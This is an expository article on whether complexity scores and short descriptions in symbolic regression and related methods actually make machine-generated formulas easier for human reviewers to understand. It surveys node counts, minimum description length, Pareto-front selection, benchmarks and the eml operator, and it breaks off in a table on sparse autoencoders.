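# Do short descriptions and low complexity scores make designs easier for people to understand?

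## What counts as complexity and what counts as understanding

Scientists and engineers use computer programs to produce designs, such as formulas that fit measurements, code, and layouts for circuits and antennas. The program generates many candidates, scores each one and keeps the best. The score often includes a complexity penalty, a term that lowers the scores of longer candidates. One common justification for the penalty is that people find short designs easier to understand.

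The people in question are often reviewers. Someone has to decide whether a machine-made formula may set a drug dose, or whether a circuit may go into production, and that person did not write the thing and may have only its description to go on. If the generator ran under instructions to keep the design short, does the reviewer find its faults more easily? That depends on what "short" means and what "understand" means, and researchers have several definitions of each. ("Design" covers any specified artefact that a reviewer may have to understand: a formula, a rule set, a program, a circuit, an antenna, a machine.)

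### How a program searches for a formula

The simplest examples come from symbolic regression, because its designs are formulas. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the form of an equation, such as the straight line y = ax + b, and the computer finds the values of a and b that best fit the data. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. The scientist supplies a list of operations, such as addition, division and sine, and the computer looks for a combination of them that fits the data.

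Many of these programs use genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection and popularised by John Koza in 1992. Desmond (2025) describes the usual steps in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*. The program starts with a population of mostly random formulas, measures how accurately each one fits the data, and discards the poor ones. It creates the next generation from the remaining formulas through mutation, which changes part of one formula, and crossover, which swaps branches between two. The cycle repeats until a formula is accurate enough or time runs out.

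With no penalty for complexity, such a search favours enormous formulas, since a polynomial with enough terms will pass exactly through any set of points. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes the traditional remedy, which is to add a fixed multiple of each formula's complexity to its prediction error and look for the lowest total. Other programs report a Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is better on accuracy or complexity without being worse on the other. Both methods require someone to express complexity as a number.

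### Counting the parts

The crudest measure of complexity is a count of parts, such as transistors in a circuit or lines in a program. The equivalent for a formula is the number of nodes when it is drawn as a tree, with operations where the branches meet and variables and constants at the tips. PySR, Cranmer's open-source symbolic regression program, uses this score by default.

The period of a pendulum is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. This formula has six nodes: L, g, the division that joins them, the square root, the constant 2π (which a computer would store as the single number 6.283), and the multiplication by that constant. The same physics takes eight nodes if the program keeps 2 and π separate, and seven if it has no square root and must use a power of 0.5.

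If all the measurements come from one laboratory, gravity is constant, so the data cannot distinguish the textbook formula from T = 2.006√L. A penalty on node count will favour the second formula, which is shorter, with four nodes. It gives the correct period in the laboratory but not on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. A reviewer who sees only this formula cannot tell from it that the period depends on gravity.

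Another score is the number of parameters, which counts only the constants that the program adjusts to fit the data. Both pendulum formulas have one. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) faults statistical criteria of this kind for leaving out the complexity of the formula's structure. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) lists several scores that depend on structure. Depth is the length of the longest path from the top of the tree to a tip. Another score adds up the sizes of all the subtrees, so nesting terms raises it more than placing them side by side. A weighted node count gives some operations more weight than others.

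Description length is the number of symbols or bits needed to write a design in a stated language. For the structure of a formula, Desmond calculates it from the number of nodes, k, and the number of distinct symbols among them, n. There are nᵏ ways to assign symbols to the nodes, so specifying one takes k log n units of information, which are bits if the logarithm has base 2. The pendulum formula has six nodes and six distinct symbols, so its structure takes 6 × log₂ 6, or about 15.5 bits, not counting any bits for the value of the constant.

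These scores can disagree about quite small formulas:

| Formula | Nodes | Depth | Summed subtree sizes | Fitted constants | Structure, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c√(L/g) | 6 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 15.5 |
| c√L | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8.0 |
| sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) | 5 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 10.0 |
| sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) | 5 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 10.0 |
| exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) | 6 | 5 | 21 | 0 | 9.5 |

The two sine formulas are Desmond's example. They have the same node count and structural bits, but physicists often meet sums of sines in oscillating systems and almost never meet nested sines. The last row is a formula that Desmond's search returned for the energy curve behind cosmic inflation, the burst of expansion in the very early universe. It had the lowest total description length of all the candidates, and it has the same number of nodes as the pendulum formula and fewer structural bits. Yet Desmond calls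 its structure "byzantine" and doubts that any sensible theory of particle physics lies behind it.

Researchers have not agreed on which score is best. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, notes that they use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably but calculate them differently. Cranmer would leave the choice to the user, because the simplest expression is the one the user can best interpret. For example, a formula containing a dilogarithm, a special function common in particle physics, looks ordinary to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids.

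### Bits for the model, bits for the data

Counting in bits has one clear advantage, which is that accuracy and complexity end up in the same unit. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, uses this to choose between models. It selects the model with the smallest value of

L(model) + L(data given model),

where L is a length in bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it with polynomials. A straight line through scattered points takes few bits to describe, but its errors are large and recording them takes many. A polynomial that hits every point leaves no errors to record, and its long list of coefficients takes up the bits instead. The smallest sum usually belongs to something in between.

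Constants also take bits to describe, and the number of bits depends on their precision. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) store each number in a network as a fraction. So 0.1 becomes 1/10, while 0.02234 becomes 1117/50,000, which takes more bits even though the number is smaller. Counting bits rather than parameters matters because, as they point out, a network could in principle hold an entire body of text in the digits of a single parameter.

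All these lengths depend on the language. If tan is on the list of operations, tan(x) has two nodes and a structural length of 2 bits; otherwise the same function is written as sin(x)/cos(x), with five nodes and 10 bits. Kolmogorov complexity, an attempt at a more universal measure, is the length of the shortest program in a general-purpose programming language that produces the object and then stops. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can produce a string that repeats 0001, but the shortest program for a string of coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the string, because the program has to contain it.

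Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This constant is negligible for very long objects but can be significant for a six-node formula. A worse problem is that no program can find the shortest program for every object, so practical methods use restricted languages. The definition also does not take the reader into account. For example, a very short program can print the first million digits of π, but they look like noise to anyone who does not recognise them.

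### What a reader can do with a design

Understanding is harder to score than complexity. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divided the vague term "interpretable" into more definite properties, two of which matter a good deal to a reviewer. Simulatability means that a person can start from the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties, and describes symbolic regression as aiming for simulatability through short expressions.

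Simulatability depends on size almost by definition, since every extra node is another step to work through. Lipton separates the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 endpoints, so a person can easily follow one case through it but would struggle to hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton argues that trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

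Size has no comparable link to decomposability. The parts of a short formula can be meaningless to everyone, and even a part that seems meaningful can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used quiz questions to test simulatability and decomposability. Some simulatability questions gave a formula and values for its variables and asked which of four numbers was closest to the output. Decomposability questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. A reader can answer the first kind correctly and still get the second wrong. One of their formulas, 5√(sin(x − 3.14)), has seven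 nodes, and a reader with a calculator can work out that it gives about 4.58 when x = −1. The same reader can easily miss a fault that a reviewer needs to catch, which is that the formula has no real value when x is between 0 and 1, because the sine is negative there.

Other experimenters use "what if" questions. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or worked out whether changing one input would change the recommendation. The researchers separately recorded accuracy, response time and a rating of how easy the rules were to use.

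Self-rated ease needs particular caution, because people can think they understand a design and still get it wrong. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) asked 271 people to rate how well they understood a program that picks restaurants for groups, and also tested them on prediction, "what if" questions and error detection. More detailed explanations improved neither the ratings nor the test scores, but the method the program used to combine the group's preferences affected both. Their later analysis favoured looking at each task separately instead of merging them into one score.

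In experiments like these, detecting an error means finding an output that breaks the stated rule. A reviewer may have to notice that the rule itself is wrong, as with the pendulum formula that leaves out gravity, which also requires knowing something about pendulums. A high score on simulation is therefore fairly weak evidence that someone would find such a fault.

### Why designers penalise length

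One reason to penalize complexity is to improve prediction on new data. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, proved a limit on how much worse a formula is likely to do on new data than on the data it was fitted to. The limit rises with the number of nodes the formula is allowed and falls as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that outputs stay bounded and that small changes in the constants cause only small changes in the output. Because the limit is only a maximum, a long formula may still predict well.

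Abudy and colleagues have experimental evidence for the same benefit. They started a genetic search from small networks that already solved language tasks perfectly, and compared the results under different penalties. On a toy fragment of English, the network selected under MDL was 2.0% from the best possible score on test data. The gaps were 12.6% and 21.0% under two standard penalties on the size of the weights, and 39.4% under a limit on complexity alone. MDL also cut the description of the hand-built starting network from 870 bits to 414. The experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether a person would find the 414-bit network easier to follow.

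Saving computing time is another reason to keep programs short. Genetic programming suffers from bloat, which *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) defines, following earlier work, as program growth without significant return in fitness. Bloated programs take longer to run. They also slow the search, because mutating code that never executes has no effect. Desmond mentions formulas that replace slow simulations and are valuable because they are portable and fast, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

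Researchers also use complexity penalties to make designs easier to read, but this use goes well beyond the evidence. A penalty can improve prediction and save computing time without making a design any clearer to a reviewer. According to Virgolin and colleagues, most work on controlling complexity in genetic programming aimed mainly to prevent overfitting (fitting the noise in the data), often by limiting bloat, rather than to improve interpretability. Researchers now use complexity scores to measure interpretability anyway. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) explicitly defines interpretability as parsimony, arguing that people can inspect and validate simpler models more easily. *GESR* (2026) counts tree nodes, and *GENSR* (2026) counts tokens and equates a lower count with "more human-readable expressions".

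A count that stands in for readability is a proxy, an easily computed substitute for something hard to measure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) compares scoring by proxy with two kinds of test that involve people. The most direct test has real experts do their real task with the design. The other is easier to run and gives ordinary people a simplified task. Scoring by proxy needs no people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the proxy. They also suspected that experts might prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it, is another reason to check that a proxy still tracks readability.

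In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) used language models in place of people to study how node count relates to ease of explanation. One model described a formula in words, adding detail until a second could reconstruct it. Longer formulas needed more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so node count accounted for about 8% of the variation. The formulas had 3 to 17 nodes, and both roles used the same small model. On four of the five datasets, the detail needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between different formulas. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about human readers, and Mayrhuber and colleagues list a study with people as future work.

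In a case more directly relevant to review, Mayrhuber and colleagues generated data from √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²). The search returned x₁x₂ every time, a three-node formula that accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the data. Every attempt to explain this formula succeeded, but it omits x₀ and x₃, and so loses structure that they say an expert in the field would have found meaningful.

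## How symbolic regression trades accuracy against complexity

A symbolic regression program usually ends its run with several formulas of different lengths, and the scientist has to choose between them. The Pareto front narrows the choice by leaving out every dominated formula. One formula dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and complexity and strictly better on one of them. Here is an example with invented numbers:

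| Nodes | Error | On the front? | Fall in log error per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | yes | – |
| 5 | 0.12 | yes | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.11 | yes | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.02 | yes | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.10 | no | – |

The nine-node formula dominates the eleven-node formula because it is shorter and has a fifth of the error. The seven-node formula stays on the front because every shorter candidate has a larger error, even though its last two nodes barely reduce the error.

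The front shows how much accuracy is lost as the formula gets shorter. Cutting the formula from nine nodes to five multiplies the error by six, and cutting it to three multiplies the error by twenty. As Desmond points out, every formula on the front is "the best" by the standard that defines it, so deciding whether a shorter formula is worth the added error requires another rule.

### How a search builds a front

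A search for a whole front needs a way to keep short formulas in the population. One common method is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective. It ranks the population in layers, starting with rank 1 for formulas that no other formula dominates. It then sets those aside, gives rank 2 to the formulas that no other remaining formula dominates, and repeats this until every formula has a rank. In the example, four formulas have rank 1 and the eleven-node formula has rank 2.

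NSGA-II fills the next generation with the best-ranked formulas first. Between formulas of equal rank, it picks the one with the larger crowding distance, which measures the gap between the formula's neighbours on either side. This keeps the selected formulas spread along the front instead of bunched at one length.

Cranmer's PySR instead keeps a list, which users call the hall of fame, of the most accurate formula it has found at each size. By default, it evolves 40 populations separately, starting from random three-node formulas, and returns some formulas from the list to the populations for further mutation. In the example, the list would hold all five formulas, because even the eleven-node formula is the most accurate of its size. Removing the dominated formulas leaves a true front.

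During its search, PySR multiplies each formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same size, rather than relying on a fixed penalty for length. A formula therefore does badly when its size is common, whether it has three nodes or nine. The aim is to explore all sizes about equally.

A front built this way is only an estimate, because the search may miss good formulas. Desmond reports a test of six programs on 100,000 points from the standard normal bell curve, whose formula takes seven nodes to write. Only an exhaustive search found it at that size. A program called Operon found it in an eleven-node form, and the other four, including PySR, returned approximations. The fronts from those five programs would therefore have overstated the lowest error possible with seven nodes.

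### Picking one formula

PySR can choose from the front automatically. *SymTorch* (2026) gives the score it uses:

score = −log(error of this formula / error of the previous one) / (nodes added),

where the previous formula is the next shortest on the front. These are the values in the last column of the table, and the nine-node formula has the highest. PySR's "best" setting adds a condition, which *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) spells out: the program considers only formulas whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest error on the front. In the example the limit is 0.03, and only the nine-node formula meets it.

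A formula's score depends on which other formulas are on the front. If the search had missed the seven-node formula, the nine-node formula's score would have been log(0.12/0.02)/4, or 0.45, and the five-node formula would have had the highest score. The limit of 1.5 times the lowest error prevents that switch here, but it causes another problem. If the search also found a fifteen-node formula with an error of 0.012, the limit would drop to 0.018, which would rule out the nine-node formula and leave only the new one.

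A fixed penalty per node is no less arbitrary. With these numbers, a penalty below 0.025 selects the nine-node formula, one between 0.025 and 0.14 selects the five-node formula, and a higher one selects the three-node formula. No penalty selects the seven-node formula. Desmond compares the PySR score to inventing a trade-off between fit and number of parameters without knowing the statistical theory that supplies one.

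The choice of rule can affect which variables appear in the selected formula. *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026) describes a search for a formula for the growth of ferroelectric domains, regions of a crystal that share one direction of electric polarisation. At the start of the experiment, PySR's "best" rule selected a formula containing both voltage and time. After the last round of measurements, it selected r = 0.00671V, which leaves out time, as the short pendulum formula left out gravity. Replacing a constant with a voltage term had greatly reduced the error while adding very few nodes, whereas formulas that combined voltage with time were longer and only modestly more accurate.

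Researchers sometimes overrule the score. For *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), physicists ran PySR 25 times and recorded both the most accurate formula and the one with the best score from each run. They chose mainly by score but in a few cases by accuracy, and they required every formula to behave well across the whole range of the data. *Generalized Parton Distributions from Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the best model as "somewhat user-defined".

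### Choosing by description length

Minimum description length removes the need for a separate rule, because it measures accuracy and complexity in the same unit. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira used it in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*. Their program generates every formula up to ten nodes from a given list of operations, fits the constants in each, and ranks the formulas by

L = −log 𝓛 + k log n + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½ log Iᵢ + log |θᵢ|) − (p/2) log 3.

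The first term, in which 𝓛 is the likelihood of the data under the fitted formula, is the information needed to record how far the data depart from the formula. The second is the information needed to record the formula's structure, which has k nodes and n distinct symbols. The third covers whole numbers cⱼ that appear when the program simplifies a formula, and the remaining terms cover the p fitted constants θᵢ. Rounding a constant saves information but makes the fit worse, so the method uses the precision that minimises the total. Iᵢ measures how sharply the fit deteriorates as a constant moves away from its best value. If a formula works only with a finely tuned constant, that constant needs more digits, which add to the total.

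Unlike the PySR score, description length depends on the amount of data, as the invented example shows. The calculation assumes that the errors are mean squared errors from Gaussian noise of unknown size, and that the five-node formula has four distinct symbols and the nine-node formula has six. It leaves out the length needed to encode the constants. The longer structure adds 9 log 6 − 5 log 4, or about 9.2 units, to the description, while its better fit removes ½ log(0.12/0.02), or about 0.9 units, for every measurement. With 10 measurements the five-node formula has a slightly shorter description, but with 20 the nine-node formula's description is much shorter.

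Bartlett and colleagues applied the method to the expansion of the universe. They combined eight building blocks into 5.2 million valid formulas, of which 134,234 were distinct. The standard theory's Friedmann equation gives the square of the expansion rate as θ₀ + θ₁(1 + z)³, where z is redshift, the stretching of light on its way to us. The constant term stands for dark energy and the cubic term for matter. More than 30 formulas had shorter total descriptions than this seven-node equation on each of two datasets.

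On 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies, the method ranked θ₀(1 + z)², which has five nodes, first. Desmond calculates that the method makes this formula about 1,240 times as probable as the Friedmann equation. Taken literally, the formula describes a universe containing only curvature. Bartlett and colleagues think the exponent of 2 more likely reflects a mix of matter, which has an exponent of 3, and dark energy, which has an exponent of 0. On that reading, the shorter formula combines two physical ingredients into one number that represents neither.

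They do not conclude that the standard equation is wrong. The short formulas behave almost identically over the range of the data, and MDL is designed to select simple formulas until the data justify a longer one. They also warn that the true formula may not be on the Pareto front, so a reviewer who looks only at the front could miss it.

MDL can also take into account which formulas are familiar in a field. Desmond describes an alternative way to score a formula's structure, which a program learns from a collection of published formulas, so that familiar combinations of operations add less to the description length. When the collection was nearly all the known theories of cosmic inflation, the search returned θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) with one list of operations and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with another, instead of the earlier nested exponentials. Desmond calls these "more reasonable". That is a physicist's opinion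 rather than a test with readers, but it suggests that familiarity matters as well as length.

### Scores that rank formulas in opposite orders

All these methods depend on how the program scores complexity. *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression* (Kommenda, Beham and colleagues, 2021) compares exp(sin(√x)) with 7x² + 3x + 5. The first has four nodes and the second has nine, yet most people who took algebra at school would find the quadratic easier to understand.

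Their own score depends on which symbols a formula uses. A constant scores 1 and a variable 2. A sum adds the scores of its parts. A product adds 1 to the score of each part and multiplies the results. Squares and square roots square the score of the expression inside them, while functions such as sine, logarithm and the exponential raise 2 to the power of the score inside. (The printed definition cubes the score inside a square root, but only squaring reproduces the paper's totals.) In exp(sin(√x)), x scores 2, the root 4, the sine 16 and the whole formula 65,536. The quadratic scores 10 + 6 + 1 = 17.

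Other scores fall between these two:

- Visitation length is another name for the summed subtree sizes described earlier. It depends mostly on the number of nodes.
- The weighted count in *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* charges 1 for variables, constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication, 2 for division and squares, 3 for sine and cosine, and 4 for exponentials, logarithms and square roots.
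- William La Cava's recursive score, which the programs FEAT and Brush use, also gives each operation a weight, but it multiplies that weight by the summed scores of the operation's inputs. Nesting therefore multiplies the cost.

The table applies them to Kommenda's pair and to Desmond's two sine formulas. The recursive row uses the weights from the weighted count for illustration, but FEAT and Brush have their own.

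| Score | exp(sin(√x)) | 7x² + 3x + 5 | sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) | sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Visitation length | 10 | 23 | 11 | 14 |
| Weighted count | 12 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Recursive score | 48 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Kommenda's score | 65,536 | 17 | 8 | 65,536 |

The quadratic is more complex than the other formula in the first pair by node count and visitation length, but simpler by the other three scores. The sine formulas have the same node count and weighted count, but their Kommenda scores differ by a factor of about 8,000.

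Order of nonlinearity, which Ekaterina Vladislavleva and colleagues proposed in 2009, measures the complexity of a formula's behaviour instead of its symbols. Roughly, it is the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate the formula to a set accuracy over the range of the data. A long expression whose graph is almost a straight line gets a low score, even if it is awkward to read. Kommenda and colleagues consider the measure rather accurate but computationally intensive.

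Decision complexity is an attempt to compare different kinds of model. *Symbolic Quantile Regression* quotes its definition as the minimum number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. Like Lipton's measure of the work needed for one prediction, decision complexity ignores the parts of a model that a given case never reaches. *Symbolic Quantile Regression* scores its own formulas with the weighted count instead.

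The choice of complexity score affects which formulas a search produces. Kommenda and colleagues ran NSGA-II 50 times on each of nine problems with four scores as the second objective, and measured the most accurate formula from each run. When the search minimised node count, these formulas averaged between 21 and 61 nodes, depending on the problem. With Kommenda's score they averaged between 47 and 86, and with a count of variables alone, between 86 and 97. Accuracy on the training data was similar in most cases, but on two problems with complicated source formulas, Kommenda's score led to much larger errors on new data than node count did. Kommenda and colleagues justify their score by intuition and call for more research on how the scores differ. They did not ask readers which formulas were clearer.

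### What the benchmarks measure

SRBench is the standard set of tests for symbolic regression programs. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) updated it and ran 25 programs 30 times on each of 24 datasets. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, and size by node count. They did not simplify the formulas beyond trivial steps such as merging constants, because the available simplification software is unreliable and sometimes makes formulas longer. So (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 count as different sizes, although they are the same function.

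No program was best on every dataset. Half of the datasets come from science, and most of those have a known equation. On almost all the datasets with a known equation, no program found a formula that dominated the accepted one. Their formulas were either longer and more accurate or shorter and less accurate. Only one program recovered an accepted law, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the period and brightness of pulsating stars.

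Aldeia and colleagues also list, for each scientific dataset, the formula on the front that is closest in accuracy and size to the accepted one. For Kepler's data on six planets, that formula is 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the size of the orbit. It has ten nodes and an R² that rounds to 1.00. But tanh levels off as a grows, while under Kepler's third law the orbital period keeps rising, so the formula would fail badly for a planet much farther out. A formula can therefore score almost perfectly on both accuracy and size and still have the wrong shape, though the benchmark's preparation of the data may have contributed here, since it shifts and rescales every variable, which adds constants to the true law.

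SRBench compares programs with one another, so it cannot show how far the best of them falls short of what is possible. Fong and Motani (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, searched exhaustively and published the formulas with the highest R² at selected lengths for 34 SRBench datasets. Developers can use these results to tell whether a poor short formula reflects a weak search or a dataset that no short formula fits. Fong and Motani assume that short expressions make explainable models, but their results cover only length and accuracy and so cannot test that assumption.

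### Node counts in place of readers

Developers still commonly report interpretability as a number of nodes, although there are exceptions, such as the interpretability formula that Virgolin and colleagues learned from a survey and the expert ratings in the SRBench++ competition. *GESR*, a 2026 paper on a genetic search guided by language models, is typical. It counts nodes on the grounds that overly complex expressions may lose their physical meaning and become hard for people to interpret. On a set of physics equations, GESR's formulas averaged 17.2 nodes, compared with 25.6 for PySR, and the paper describes its output as "concise and interpretable". The evaluation covers fit, node count, speed, the contribution of the language models and an application to chaotic systems, but it doesn't test the formulas on readers.

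*GENSR*, also from 2026, describes symbolic regression as a search for interpretable expressions and scores each candidate as R² minus a multiple of its complexity. The paper compares GENSR with 18 other programs on accuracy, complexity and running time. Based on each program's average ranks, GENSR is on the leading Pareto front. This shows that its formulas tend to be short for their accuracy, but again none of the measures involves a reader.

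A formula with a low complexity score can fail even the limited check of whether an expert finds it plausible. *A Simple Analytic Distribution Function for Cosmological Dark Matter Haloes* (2026) used PySR to describe the clumps of dark matter that surround galaxies. The researchers discarded every expression with a complexity above 20 and transformed the variables to encourage physically sensible results, but they still judged only about half of the expressions to be physical.

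In one case, the developers of a program preferred the longer formula themselves. Song, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*, use language models to propose formulas along with a reason for each, and they adopt node count as "a proxy for interpretability". One of their datasets records the brightness of a supernova, an exploding star, before and after its peak at time t = 0. PySR found a 15-node formula:

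0.969 / √(exp(0.0834(t + cos t)) + 0.000038 exp(−t)).

Their own program found one with 22 nodes:

exp(−0.0215(t + |t|) − 0.0022(t − |t|)²).

The two formulas are almost equally accurate on held-out data, with errors of 0.0146 and 0.0144, so a complexity penalty of 0.0001 per node would have favored PySR's shorter formula. Song and colleagues argue that the longer formula is easier to interpret because each part describes a separate phase. Before the peak, t + |t| is zero, so only the squared term is active and it describes the rise. After the peak, t − |t| is zero and the other term describes the decay. In the shorter formula, both exponentials act at all times, and the cosine has no obvious physical meaning. Song and colleagues did not test either formula on readers, so this is the developers' view of their own result.

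## Mathematical results on short descriptions that are hard to understand

Mathematicians have proved some facts about short descriptions. The proofs deal with symbols, computing steps and circuits, so applying any of them to a human reviewer requires a further argument.

### The shortest description depends on the language

The result that a change of programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant is called the invariance theorem. In symbols, for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

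|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A and K_B are the Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages. To prove it, write an interpreter for B in language A. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, and adds the same number of bits every time. An interpreter for A written in B gives the other half.

An interpreter might take 1,000 bits, while the structure of the pendulum formula takes about 15.5. Among designs of that size, a constant of 1,000 bits allows any ranking. For example, any language can be modified so that the single bit 0 stands for a chosen design and every other program gets an extra 1 at the front. The new language can still describe everything, and the other programs are each only one bit longer, but no design has a shorter description than the chosen one.

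A less artificial example comes from Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*. Andrzej Odrzywołek, a physicist, wanted to know how few buttons could do the work of a scientific calculator, and after a long computer search he got down to two. One is the number 1. The other is the operation

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y).

The exponential takes one use of it, because ln 1 = 0 and so eml(x, 1) = exp(x). The natural logarithm takes three uses, one inside another:

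1. eml(1, x) = e − ln x
2. eml(e − ln x, 1) = exp(e − ln x) = eᵉ/x
3. eml(1, eᵉ/x) = e − ln(eᵉ/x) = e − (e − ln x) = ln x

So ln x = eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), which has seven nodes instead of the usual two. Anyone who remembers the rules for logarithms can check this in a minute or two, but few people would recognise the seven-node version as a logarithm without working it out.

The identity also has a fault that is easy to miss. Step 3 uses the equality ln(eᵉ/x) = e − ln x, which holds for positive x but fails for negative x, where the logarithm is a complex number. For example, the standard value of ln(−1) is iπ, but the formula gives −iπ. Odrzywołek suggests ways to correct the sign.

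His compiler, a program that translates ordinary formulas into eml form, often produces long results, and a direct search finds shorter ones for many of them:

| Expression | Nodes in ordinary notation | Nodes from the eml compiler | Shortest eml form found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ln x | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| −x | 2 | 57 | 15 |
| x × y | 3 | 41 | 17 |
| x + y | 3 | 27 | 19 |
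| π | 1 | 193 | none found; more than 53 |

The expression for π uses eml 96 times and the number 1 97 times. A shorter one may exist, since the search had only reached expressions of length 53. Evaluating the expression by hand would require complex numbers, because π comes from the logarithm of −1.

Switching to eml also reverses some complexity rankings. In ordinary notation x + y has three nodes and exp(exp(exp(x))) has four, but in eml form the sum has 19 and the triple exponential has seven. A penalty on eml nodes would therefore push a search towards the kind of nested exponentials that Desmond found implausible in a theory of cosmic inflation. Requiring a single operator still leaves several languages to choose from. Odrzywołek's *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) lists several alternatives to eml, including exp(x)/ln(y), which needs the constant e instead of 1.

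Engineering formulas also get longer in eml form. *Evaluating the Exp-Minus-Log Sheffer Operator for Battery Characterization* (Ipek, 2026) examines a standard battery model that updates a voltage at each time step with one exponential and a few arithmetic operations. Ipek estimates that each update takes 67 nodes in eml form. Ipek still sees a use for eml in searching for formulas, and Odrzywołek argues that a successful search gives a result people can read as ordinary functions, though this requires translating the result back from eml.

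The extra length here grows with the formula, whereas the extra length allowed by the invariance theorem is fixed. It grows because eml notation has no way to define ln once and then reuse the name. A language with definitions would need to write out the seven nodes only once, and people read in something like that language, using named ideas they have already learned. The theorem doesn't establish whether length measured in a reader's own vocabulary tracks understanding, but it does mean that using length in the generator's vocabulary to predict what the reader will find easy requires separate evidence.

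Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that "prefer the simpler model" has no fixed meaning without a specified language, because any hypothesis with a short description in one encoding has a long description in another. Counting parameters doesn't avoid this problem, since choosing the parameters is also choosing an encoding, and a family of curves with only one parameter can be flexible enough to fit almost anything.

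Their main subject is why large neural networks predict so well, but they make a distinction that also applies to formulas. The classical theorems that link simplicity to good prediction concern the whole class of models a program may choose from, not the individual model it picks. The limit that Nomura and colleagues proved is of this kind, because it depends on how many nodes the search allows. A program that chooses from 100 enormous formulas can have the same guarantee as one that chooses from 100 tiny ones, so the guarantee gives no reason to think that the chosen formula is short, let alone readable.

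### Which description of a neural network should be short?

Researchers who explain neural networks face the same choice of language. At each token (a word or part of a word), the small language model GPT-2 represents its internal state as a list of 768 numbers, hardly any of which mean anything to a person on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train it to use as few features as possible at a time, treating this sparsity as a proxy for interpretability.

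Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length instead. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, then the description takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because each active feature needs a strength and an address in the dictionary. They compare three ways of describing GPT-2's state, with 7 bits for each strength:

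| Description | Active items | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw list of numbers | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| A published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

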